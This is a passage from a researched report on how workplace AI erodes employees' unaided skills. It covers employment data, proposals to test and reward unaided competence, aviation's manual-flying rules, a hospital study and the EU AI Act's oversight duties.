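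Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to the others, so the later decline is not just the end of a pandemic boom.

The size of the gap depends on the sample and the method. It is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP sample has more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. Earlier versions of the paper emphasised estimates adjusted for changes at each firm, which showed a relative decline of 13 percent and later 16 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), where they say that such estimates still show a relative decline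 but have become more sensitive to technical choices. The 19 percent figure comes from the simpler comparison, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

Wu reported in September 2026 that unemployment among graduates had not spiked. This is evidence against a general collapse in opportunities for young people, but it is consistent with the payroll figures. A graduate who stayed at university does not count as unemployed, and one who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job is employed. Job changes like the second would exaggerate the gap between exposed and comparison occupations, because each one removes a worker from the first group and adds one to the other.

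IBM cites the Budget Lab at Yale, which called concerns about AI displacing today's workforce "largely speculative". It also cites a Citadel Securities report that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. Postings are a weaker guide to employment than payrolls, because an employer can advertise a job without filling it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI has led employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

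Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI appears to have fallen in the firms ADP covers. AI is plausibly part of the cause, but how large a part is not settled.

### What payroll data cannot show

A payroll record begins when a firm hires someone, so it contains nothing about a vacancy that a manager decided not to open. The payroll would show one fewer young employee whether the manager had a cost target and an AI assistant that did the junior work, had lost customers, or had spent the salary on AI. Half of the leaders BSI surveyed said that AI investment had taken resources from other projects.

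Asking managers would not fully establish whether AI caused a vacancy to disappear. In BSI's survey, 53 percent of leaders said that AI served as a justification for efficiency measures, job cuts or hiring freezes, slightly more than said it had reduced entry-level opportunities. Some of those who blame AI for a missing vacancy may therefore be repeating a convenient explanation. Qazinform's *AI squeezes entry-level job opportunities* reports that BSI's earlier survey also examined the annual reports of 123 multinational companies and found automation almost seven times as prominent as training or education. Annual reports show what companies like to tell investors, which may differ from why they stopped hiring.

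Payroll records also don't show what new hires have learned. An insurer that halved its intake but taught each trainee to settle difficult claims by hand could end up with more capable senior handlers than one that kept hiring 20 trainees a year and let the AI assistant do their work. Yet the second insurer would appear from these records to be investing more in its future.

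## Proposals to change what is measured and rewarded

An insurer whose payroll and weekly figures don't show whether claims handlers can still do the job could start measuring that, or stop rewarding people for handing the job to AI. Researchers and management advisers propose both changes. They base their arguments on models and on what companies have done, and cite no trial that measured skill before and after such a change.

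### Keeping AI use out of performance reviews

Usage metrics directly reward staff for handing work to AI, so dropping them weakens the incentive to do so. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an article for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) calls company-wide token totals meaningless and individual scores harmful. Conaway argues that staff game the scores, waste money, accept poor code, burn out, and hide their best prompts from colleagues they want to outrank, but does not give loss of skill as a reason. Conaway grants that tracking can get reluctant developers to try the tools and help identify who might teach the others.

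Conaway suggests instead counting tokens by team, application or type of use. A claims team could keep such a count without rewarding anyone for it. If the AI assistant had drafted every subsidence decision for six months, the team leader would know from the count that nobody had practised drafting one.

SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reported in August 2026 that the language-learning company Duolingo had reversed a 2025 decision to make AI use a performance metric in its own right. Luis von Ahn, the chief executive, said the company would not force people to use AI where it did not help them do their jobs. SHRM does not report whether staff then did more of the work themselves.

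The metric may also return under another name. In a June article, SHRM quotes Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, who predicts that within a year many large companies will rate staff on "AI fluency", based on some count of usage. The article closes with the consultant Wesley Paterson's advice to "Stop tracking activity. Start tracking capability." He suggests watching decision speed, error rates and customer satisfaction, but people and AI produce those results together. On the invented claims team, a handler who settled one claim in ten by hand would no longer be marked down for low AI use, but she would still settle 100 claims a week while a colleague settled 120.

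### Judging managers over more years

Caosun and Aral propose changing managers' incentives to push AI. Companies already hold back part of some executives' pay for years, or reclaim it if results turn out badly. Caosun and Aral would apply the same idea to skill by making a manager's bonus or promotion depend partly on how her staff's abilities had developed. They suggest judging junior staff on demonstrated competence instead of volume of work.

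Their formulas give a rough idea of how large such a bonus would have to be. In the earlier worked case, a manager with a three-year horizon uses AI about twice as heavily as a patient decision-maker would. To bring her use down to the patient level, the firm would have to pay her, every year, 57.5 percent as much for each unit of her team's unaided skill as it pays her for a unit of output, so a token bonus would change little. The firm would also give up some of the early gain, since output would rise by 11 percent on adoption instead of 19.

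Without a skill measure, lengthening the evaluation period only helps if the period is very long. In the same worked case, the two levels of AI use still produce almost the same output after three years. Long periods are also difficult in practice because handlers change teams, and a manager may inherit people whose skills her predecessor allowed to decline. She may also have left the company before anyone knows how her own staff developed.

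Catrinescu shows how much the evaluation period can matter to a firm that runs short of senior staff. In the scenario with the most capable AI, the work that nobody is left to do has a present value below €1,000 per unit of the firm's workload at the discount rate of a manager with a three-year horizon. The same loss is worth €36,000 at the rate of a worker with a ten-year horizon, and €190,000 at 2 percent a year. Lower rates also raise the value of the wage savings, so these figures do not prove that the firm loses overall, but they suggest that a manager with a three-year horizon has almost no reason to count the loss.

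Caosun and Aral infer this proposal from their model. They name no firm that ties managers' pay to the later skill of their staff.

### Testing people without AI

Regular tests without AI give team leaders a measure of unaided skill, which their screens do not show. Caosun and Aral recommend such tests, and suggest asking people to explain their reasoning as well as hand in results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives a reason why employers cannot judge skill from work records alone: people can use the same AI tool in different ways while they learn, and the difference appears only when they have to perform without it.

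Organisations also have to decide what to test. In the Tuck School of Business podcast, Taylor advises leaders to check whether their people can still detect errors. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model*, which summarises Caosun and Aral's paper and applies it to examinations, recommends tasks in which candidates have to interpret a situation, check whether an answer is plausible and justify a decision. A test for claims handlers might use a file with a finished draft that gets the cause of the damage wrong.

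Gartner (2025) predicted that through 2026 the decline of critical thinking would push half of the world's organisations to require "AI-free" skills assessments. The prediction concerned hiring, and a test at the job interview would show only what a new employee could do on arrival. The employer would have to repeat the test to learn whether she still had those skills two years later.

### Two teams with equal output

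Suppose the insurer has two claims teams, North and South, with ten handlers each. Every quarter, each handler settles one past claim in a supervised room without the assistant. Both teams get the same ten claims, and two experts mark the answers without knowing which team they came from.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled per week | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Errors in an audit of 100 claims | 0 | 0 |
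| Unaided test, this quarter | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Range compatible with that score | 60–98% | 31–83% |
| Unaided test, last four quarters | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Range compatible with that score | 77–96% | 45–74% |

The audit cannot distinguish between the teams because the assistant is usually right. If one draft in fifty is wrong and handlers catch wrong drafts as often as they settle test claims correctly, North would let through about two bad decisions a week and South about ten. In a random sample of 100 claims, the most likely number of errors would still be zero for either team.

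The test separates them, but it takes more than one quarter. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, and after ten cases they overlap heavily. Two teams that each settle 75 percent of claims correctly on average would still differ by three or more cases in about one quarter in five, by chance. After a year the ranges no longer overlap, but each score is then an average of twelve months in which skill may have changed.

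Smaller losses are much harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent, the insurer would need about 200 cases from before the fall and 200 from after it. At ten cases a quarter, each set would take five years to collect. Even with 1,443 colonoscopies, the Polish endoscopy study's estimate of the drop had a wide range.

More realistically, the insurer could use ten cases as a warning, running a larger test whenever a team gets six or fewer right.

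| Claims the team would settle correctly alone | Chance of an alarm in one quarter | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 12% | 40% |
| 60% | 62% | 98% |

This rule would rarely flag a well-practised team and would almost certainly flag a badly weakened one within a year, but it would miss many teams in between. Splitting the test to cover both settling and checking makes each half weaker still. For example, a team that misses a third of wrong drafts has a 13 percent chance of catching all five in a set of five.

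The test takes only ten hours of handlers' time per team each quarter. In that time they could settle 30 claims with the assistant, or 0.2 percent of the quarter's output. Marking and supervision take additional time.

To tell whether the assistant caused South's score, the insurer needs a baseline from before the assistant was introduced. If the team also got six of ten then, it has not lost skill, and the weakness is older than the assistant. An insurer that has not yet introduced AI can easily collect this baseline. One that introduced it two years ago can only compare teams or retest from now on.

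Team totals can also hide differences between handlers. South's 24 correct answers over a year might come from ten handlers who are each right about 60 percent of the time, or from six who got all their cases right and four who got none. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) argues that neither present performance nor a population average is generally enough to predict the long-run effects of AI, because people's histories of using it shape how skill is distributed. The insurer would have to keep results for each handler to see the difference.

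### Rehearsal and surveillance

Once a bonus depends on the test, Goodhart's law also applies to the test. A team leader could drill her handlers on the most likely claims, have them cram the week before, or give the weakest the day off. People might also cheat, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, where much less was at stake.

Rehearsing for the test does less harm than aiming at a target did in Goodhart's example of central banks, because it makes handlers practise settling claims by hand, which is what the insurer wants. If the insurer draws the test cases at random from recent real claims and does not announce the date, the best way to prepare is to stay competent at the whole job, whereas a published list of ten standard cases would lead handlers to practise only those ten. A random draw will contain few subsidence claims, however, so the insurer also has to include some rare and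 difficult cases deliberately.

People have little reason to cheat on a test that affects nobody's pay, but they may also have little reason to try, and a careless answer looks the same as lost skill. The proposal to pay managers for their teams' skill raises the stakes where it matters most that nobody cheats. If an insurer adopted both proposals, it would be better for someone other than the managers to run the test.

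Staff may see the test as surveillance. SHRM's August article reports that one in three workers worldwide is at least moderately concerned about losing their job within a year because of how their organisation is introducing AI. A handler with that worry could reasonably suspect that the test would be used to decide whom to dismiss. Reporting only team totals would reassure her, but it would also hide the four colleagues who got every case wrong. The insurer could keep individual results with a trainer who has no say over pay or dismissal, but this works only if staff believe it.

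A handler who could show her test scores to another employer would have more reason to keep in practice, since her skill would help her get the next job. Her current employer might dislike this because she could leave more easily. Published team results would let applicants see which insurers keep their staff in practice. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, this can give firms competing for staff a reason to offer more practice.

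### An executive answerable for skill

Caosun and Aral observe that existing governance structures do not require anyone to account for the cost of lost skill. A natural response is to give a named executive that duty. This would help where people notice the loss but nobody is responsible for it.

Advice to personnel chiefs does not necessarily make them responsible for explaining a result such as South's six out of ten. Gartner (2026), for example, advises them to set up forums where early-career staff can learn from each other, give those staff access to experienced colleagues, and let them practise on AI simulators, but none of these steps requires a personnel chief to explain such a score.

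An answerable executive would report the test results to the board beside output and cost. Catrinescu suggests three further measures and says that none of them appears in management accounts today:

- how much unaided practice juniors get on work that AI cannot do
- how much senior time goes into such work
- how many years of unaided practice it would take to turn the firm's present juniors into seniors

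In Catrinescu's baseline, the third figure rises from 4.9 years in 2022 to 9.0 in 2035, even though the firm's output has barely fallen by then. The first two figures can come from records of who does which tasks, but the third depends on an assessment of juniors' skill and an assumed speed of learning.

The executive would also need power over decisions that depend on skill, such as withdrawing a tool or halving trainee intake. At the accounting firm that replaced its fixed-asset software, such an executive could have asked the team to prepare one client's report without the software before managers switched it off. The firm would then have discovered the missing skill before any client's figures were wrong.

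It is easy to make someone responsible for preserving skill without giving them any power. An executive whose bonus depends on output has the same conflict as any other manager. If the bonus depends on the test results instead, the executive has a reason to make the test easy, so a separate department, such as internal audit, could choose the cases. Caosun and Aral identify the gap in responsibility but do not test whether filling it preserves skill.

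### Rivals that do not test

A test that reduced an insurer's output by 0.2 percent would hardly make it uncompetitive, but acting on the result could. In the worked case, a firm that chose the patient decision-maker's level of AI use would produce less than an impatient rival for about three years. In that time, a rival with lower costs might win many of its customers.

Caosun and Aral suggest that regulators in highly skilled professions should ask whether standards for using AI need to cover its long-term effects on expertise. If every insurer had to test its claims handlers and keep their skill above a minimum level, none could undercut the others by letting that skill decline. But the rule would also apply to firms whose AI was good enough to make the skill unnecessary, and regulators would find it no easier than employers do to design a test that firms could not rehearse for.

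### Paying less for output

An employer that cannot measure skill well can weaken the rewards for output instead of adding a reward for skill. This remedy follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

Random variation in scores on a ten-case test strengthens the case for small output bonuses. A team that settles three claims in four correctly would score from six to nine in most quarters. At £500 per correct answer, its bonus could swing by £1,500 with no change in skill. The insurer could limit these swings by keeping the test bonus, which rewards practice, small, but it would then have to keep the output bonus small too. If an hour of practice and an hour of ordinary claims work are equally tiring, handlers will put their time into whichever pays more, so the insurer will get some of each only if the two pay the same.

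Changing the bonus would lower output. If handlers responded by settling one claim in ten by hand, each would complete 100 a week instead of 120. If they also worked 5 percent less without the bonus, that would fall to 95, about a fifth below the original. The insurer would also find it harder to reward its fastest people, and some might leave for a rival that paid by the claim. These numbers are invented. A real insurer might lose more or less output, and could find out by changing the bonus in some teams first.

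Weaker output rewards might also fail to get workers to practise again. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker on a fixed wage does not mind how she divides her time. But settling a claim by hand is usually harder than correcting a draft, so even on a fixed wage she has a reason to choose the draft, as the accountants had for relying on their software. An insurer that stopped penalising practice would still have to ask for it and set aside time for it.

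## Proposals to keep people practising

Airlines have been asking for practice for longer than insurers have, because automatic systems took over most routine flying decades ago. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes restoring the practice that automation displaced as a straightforward remedy for lost skill in principle. It has been more complicated in aviation, because someone has to decide which parts of the job pilots should practise and when they can do so safely.

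### What the regulator asks of airlines

In *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert issued in January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. The FAA had found an increase in manual flying errors in records of normal flights, incidents and accidents. It warned that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills and could leave pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It added that pilots on flights with extra crew may get little practice because more people share the flying. The alert does not give the size of the increase or show that automation caused it.

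A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), recommends that airlines permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for an entire departure or arrival. It says the captain should decide each time, considering the weather, the traffic, the crew's experience and anything wrong with the aircraft. It advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they rest on scientific evidence.

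A quota of manual flying hours would be easy to record but would also become a target. A pilot could fill ten hours by holding the aircraft straight and level, which is not the skill an emergency requires. Leaving the choice to the captain avoids this problem, but a captain who is always busy could then postpone practice indefinitely.

Airlines may replace the recommendations in both alerts with equally effective measures. The same is true of those in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a still-active advisory circular that covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automated systems. But the FAA has also added manual manoeuvres to the training that airlines must provide. For example, pilots must practise flying without a reliable airspeed reading and recovering from a stall or a bounced landing.

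Airlines differ on whether to encourage manual flying. EASA, the European aviation regulator, reports in a safety bulletin that some European operators told pilots to use full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged them to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Neither FAA alert includes evidence that pilots perform better at airlines that encourage manual flying.

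### Which flying skills fade

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what 16 pilots could still do with less automation in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

Casner told Inside Science that the researchers took the automation away in stages. With the autopilot off, pilots steered by hand but still followed the flight director, a display that shows them which way to steer. Without the flight director, they had to work out the steering from their instruments. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going, which Casner called "flat-out intellectual work".

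The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more serious trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation is on.

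Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost or how fast. Their study supports only the conclusion that pilots accustomed to automation found the thinking harder than the steering when they had to do both. FAA safety material nevertheless cites it for the claim that cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice.

That difference affects what counts as useful practice. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director is mainly practising steering, the skill that seems to last anyway. The 2017 alert's request that airlines allow flying with the flight director off as well is therefore important. Similarly, a claims handler who read the assistant's decision and then wrote the letter herself would practise writing letters but not deciding claims. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study likewise learned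 no more from retyping the AI's code than from pasting it.

### What offices lack

Pilots need a licence, train in simulators and have to pass recurrent checks of their skill to keep flying. Most offices have no equivalent. An insurer could build a claims simulator fairly cheaply by reusing old files for which it already knows the right answer. Licences and recurrent checks are harder to copy because they depend on an outside authority that can stop someone from working.

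Flying by hand also reduces an airline's output very little. If a pilot flies an approach manually in good weather, the passengers arrive at about the same time. But a claims handler who settles a claim without the assistant takes 40 minutes longer, and the extra time shows in her weekly figures.

Airlines pay for simulator equipment and have to take pilots off the schedule to use it. But the rules require every US airline to provide the training, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it, and it has to go ahead even in a busy quarter. Voluntary manual flying on passenger flights is easier to drop, because the FAA recommends it for times when the workload is low. An insurer that copied only the voluntary part would depend on quiet weeks for its staff to practise.

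### What the hospital staff tried

Ehsan and colleagues report that only a minority of clinicians in the radiotherapy study took steps to keep in practice, and that the hospital did not organise these efforts. One clinician made at least one treatment plan a week without the AI, and compared this to sharpening a blade.

The clinician with the weekly plan had to find the time personally, and the hospital could have used that time for more patients. Nothing protected the habit if the caseload grew. The oncologist who recorded a weekly manual session as quality assurance had better protection, because a hospital is less likely to cancel a safety check than somebody's private exercise. But managers who believe the session is there to check the AI may drop it once they consider the AI reliable.

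A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's treatment plan before seeing it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. Predicting the plan made them think about the patient before the AI's answer could influence them, and they learned at once how far off they were. However, the bet rewarded matching the AI even when its plan was not the best. If the AI had a consistent fault, colleagues could win by learning to reproduce it. Comparing predictions with the plan the team finally approved would reduce this problem.

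Ehsan and colleagues took a more formal approach by adding a display to the planning system to show who had changed earlier plans and why. It could include facts missing from the AI's data, such as a foreign patient's visa expiring before treatment ended. Only clinicians could see the records, they could hide their names, and the hospital kept the data separate from performance figures. These protections may explain why staff were willing to record their disagreements with the AI.

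Participants said that the display also made them less likely to accept the AI's plan blindly. But some dosimetrists reported a decline in month 9, after several months with the display, and it is unclear whether the display had slowed that decline or had no effect. Reading how a colleague solved a difficult case gives less practice than solving it. The display takes little time to read, but somebody has to write the reasons, which are easy to shorten when the department is busy.

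### Detecting and recovering from skill loss

Ehsan and colleagues worked with the clinicians to develop these ideas into a framework with three steps, called sense, contain and recover. Staff look for signs that people have stopped thinking about the AI's output, interrupt the habit, and then rebuild the skill. In one example, the software puts a red dot on a borderline plan if a clinician approved it with a single click. A colleague then reviews the plan without the AI, and the team records any change and the reason for it.

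For recovery, the participants proposed monthly drills in which staff draft plans without AI. They also wanted a list of cases the hospital would never automate, and a rule that some of the time saved by AI should go to practice and peer review.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the framework in two workshops. Seven healthcare workers applied it to an imagined case at the hospital, and ten software developers, researchers and managers applied it to an imagined billing program. The participants liked it and said it gave them words for a problem they had struggled to explain to managers. They did not use it in real work, and the improvements they described, such as a doctor who felt like a doctor again, happened only in the imagined scenarios. Ehsan and colleagues propose a trial that would compare teams with and without the framework and track their skill over time.

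The warning signs would need testing too. A clinician may approve a plan quickly because they have stopped paying attention or because they are an expert who recognises a good plan. Approval speed therefore reflects effort more than skill, and anyone who knew that quick approvals triggered the red dot could avoid it by waiting half a minute before clicking. Testing clinicians without AI would better show whether the drills were working.

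The participants doubted that the routines would last. They suggested adding the share of completed drills to existing quality reports and appointing staff in turn to promote the routines. One engineer warned that the effort would fail once it became a formality. Reporting completion rates would not prevent that, because a careless plan would count the same as a careful one.

Some parts of the framework would be easier than others to skip in a busy quarter. Nothing would stop staff from skipping a monthly drill. If the software held back a borderline plan until a second clinician had written a reason, staff would have to complete that step, although they could write something meaningless. Both measures would reduce the hospital's output, and the hospital might object for the reasons already given by the administrator who expected trouble winning support for practice time.

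### Letting the software assign the practice

People often choose a quick method over a slow one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest giving some of that choice to the system that distributes the work. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, concerns software that divides a job into tasks and assigns each to an AI agent or a person. A system designed purely for efficiency would give people only the rare and difficult cases, which is Bainbridge's irony again.

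One proposal is to introduce "minor inefficiencies" by having the system occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to AI, purely to maintain their skills. On a claims team, for example, the system could hide the AI's draft for one file in ten, chosen at random. The random choice would keep handlers from practising only on the easiest claims.

The handler would still settle fewer claims, so the insurer would have to change how it counted them. A claim settled by hand takes three times as long, so it could count as three. In the invented 40-hour week, a handler who settled 90 claims with the assistant and 10 by hand would be credited with 120, the same as a colleague who used the assistant for everything. The insurer would still be 20 claims short, but the handler would no longer appear to be at fault.

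The routing would continue through a busy quarter unless somebody changed the setting, and a team leader with a backlog could do that in a few seconds. It would be safer if she needed permission from someone whose bonus did not depend on that quarter's output.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest requiring experts to explain their judgements in writing or do a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the decision has gone wrong and list the likely causes. Either takes less time than doing the whole task and focuses attention on the reasoning, which Casner's pilots found hardest. But a handler with a weekly target could have the assistant write the explanation, and even an honest reviewer may stop thinking if the system demands reasons too often. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger when discussing human oversight and recommend asking for more effort only when a case is important or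 uncertain.

### Tasks that stretch a beginner

Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track what each junior employee can do and assign tasks just beyond that level. The AI would at first work alongside the junior and supply a template or outline, then withdraw this help as the junior improved. They think this would teach more than watching an AI work. The aim is to keep juniors from missing the chance to build skills, since firms are likely to start by automating the narrow, repetitive tasks that beginners used to learn from.

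Catrinescu, by contrast, would start juniors on work that AI cannot do. Under the first proposal, a trainee claims handler might settle simple leaks by hand before moving on to subsidence, while under Catrinescu's she would start with the claims that the assistant handles badly. An insurer could test which works better by training one group of recruits each way.

Shell already requires something similar to the first approach. Its junior staff have to define a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they may use AI to refine it, according to BCG's article on de-skilling. BCG reports that early results include better questions and faster progress toward independent work, but gives no figures or comparison group.

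Matching tasks to skill would require assessing how well each junior works without AI, which few firms do. It would also be expensive at first, because a beginner is slow on a task at the edge of her ability and a senior colleague has to check the result. The employer pays for this, but another employer may benefit if she leaves. In a busy quarter, the firm would probably cut the senior's checking time first, and the junior would then practise without finding out what she had got wrong.

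Tomašev and colleagues do not report a trial of any of these proposals.

### An hour, a day or a week without AI

A simpler approach is to schedule practice. BCG's article describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case discussions, design exercises and industry briefings. It also describes an American telecommunications company that is introducing an annual three-day event where teams build a working prototype without AI.

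A session with a fixed date is more likely to continue, because nobody has to find time for it each week. But an hour without AI maintains a skill only if people use that skill during the hour. A loan officer at the bank might enjoy a case discussion and still not have assessed a loan application alone for a year.

David Martin, BCG's head of people and organisation, advises employees to take a week off from AI every quarter to prove that they can still do the job as well without it, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?*, which relays an interview he gave to Business Insider. The week would serve partly as a test, since a person who struggled would learn that she depended on AI more than her usual results showed.

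The next table applies several of these ideas to one claims handler over a 13-week quarter, using the speeds from the earlier example. The prediction exercise is assumed to take ten minutes per file, in which she reads the file and writes down her own decision before opening the assistant's draft.

| Practice | Claims settled | Lost output | Hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,560 | 0% | 0 |
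| One claim a week by hand | 1,534 | 1.7% | 13 |
| One day a month by hand | 1,512 | 3.1% | 24 |
| Prediction before one draft in ten | 1,486 | 4.8% | 25 |
| One week a quarter by hand | 1,480 | 5.1% | 40 |

All of these would reduce output much less than settling one claim in ten by hand, which reduced it by a sixth. They also provide much less practice, and none of the proposals comes with evidence on how much is enough. Prediction takes little time per claim, but an hour of it reduces output more than an hour of settling claims by hand, because the handler still has to do the ordinary work afterwards. It could still be the better use of an hour, since she would spend all of it deciding claims and none of it typing letters.

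The week without AI is the hardest proposal to fit into a business. If all ten handlers took the same week, the team would settle 400 claims instead of 1,200, and the other 800 customers would wait. If they took turns, the team's total would fall by only 80 each week, but one handler would always be far behind the others on the team leader's screen. Martin addressed his advice to employees, so each handler would have to explain that week's figures to a manager who might not have agreed to the week without AI.

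Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management also advises individuals, but his advice is for their employers too. Stackpole reports his four recommendations in *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back*. People should accept that they learn through difficult thinking, and develop skills they can use without AI, such as negotiating or responding to a client in a meeting. They should spend some of the time that AI saves on learning, and use AI as a tutor instead of having it give them answers.

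The experiments offer some support for the last suggestion, because people who asked AI for hints or explanations generally did better afterwards than those who asked it for solutions. But So's own explanation of why people become dependent raises a doubt about the other three. He says the demand for higher output is difficult to resist because it is hard to tell which colleagues are using AI. A handler who follows his advice would be competing with any colleagues who do not.

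In principle there should be time for practice. In a separate survey by BCG (2026), 42 percent of frontline employees who regularly used AI said it saved them at least a full working day a week. One hour of practice would take at most an eighth of that. However, employees have that hour only if their employer has not already raised its targets to absorb the whole day. The hospital's board, for example, wanted a larger rise in productivity than faster planning had delivered.

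### What European law requires

Ehsan and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act gives firms one reason to preserve human expertise, since it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A legal duty could protect practice, as compulsory training does in aviation, because competitors would have to meet it too. Three articles of the Act concern the competence of people who use AI.

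Article 4 deals with AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The original text, in force since February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The change matters little for people's ability to work without AI, because both versions are about understanding AI. For example, a claims handler could learn how language models make mistakes and still be unable to tell what cracked a customer's wall.

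Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and reject or reverse their output. These requirements help a competent overseer, but being able to reject a draft does not help someone who cannot tell that it is wrong.

Article 26 comes closest to a duty to maintain skill. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article does not expressly require the organisation to keep them in practice, but there is a good argument that it does so indirectly. Oversight has to continue for as long as the system is in use, and someone who has forgotten the work since being appointed no longer has the necessary competence.

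The argument's weakness is that the Act does not specify what competence is necessary. A firm could say that its overseers need to understand the system and recognise unusual output, but not to be able to do the original task. The Act also sets no test or minimum amount of practice, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. The FAA, by contrast, names the manoeuvres that pilots must practise.

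Articles 14 and 26 would probably not cover the invented claims team. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, judging whether people are creditworthy, and pricing life and health insurance, but not settling household claims. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported these later dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

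From the end of 2027, an insurer that used AI to price health cover in the EU would need competent overseers, and so would its competitors. The insurer would pay for keeping them in practice. The duty would apply even in a busy quarter, but because nobody has to test the overseers, the insurer could cancel their practice sessions and still appear to comply.
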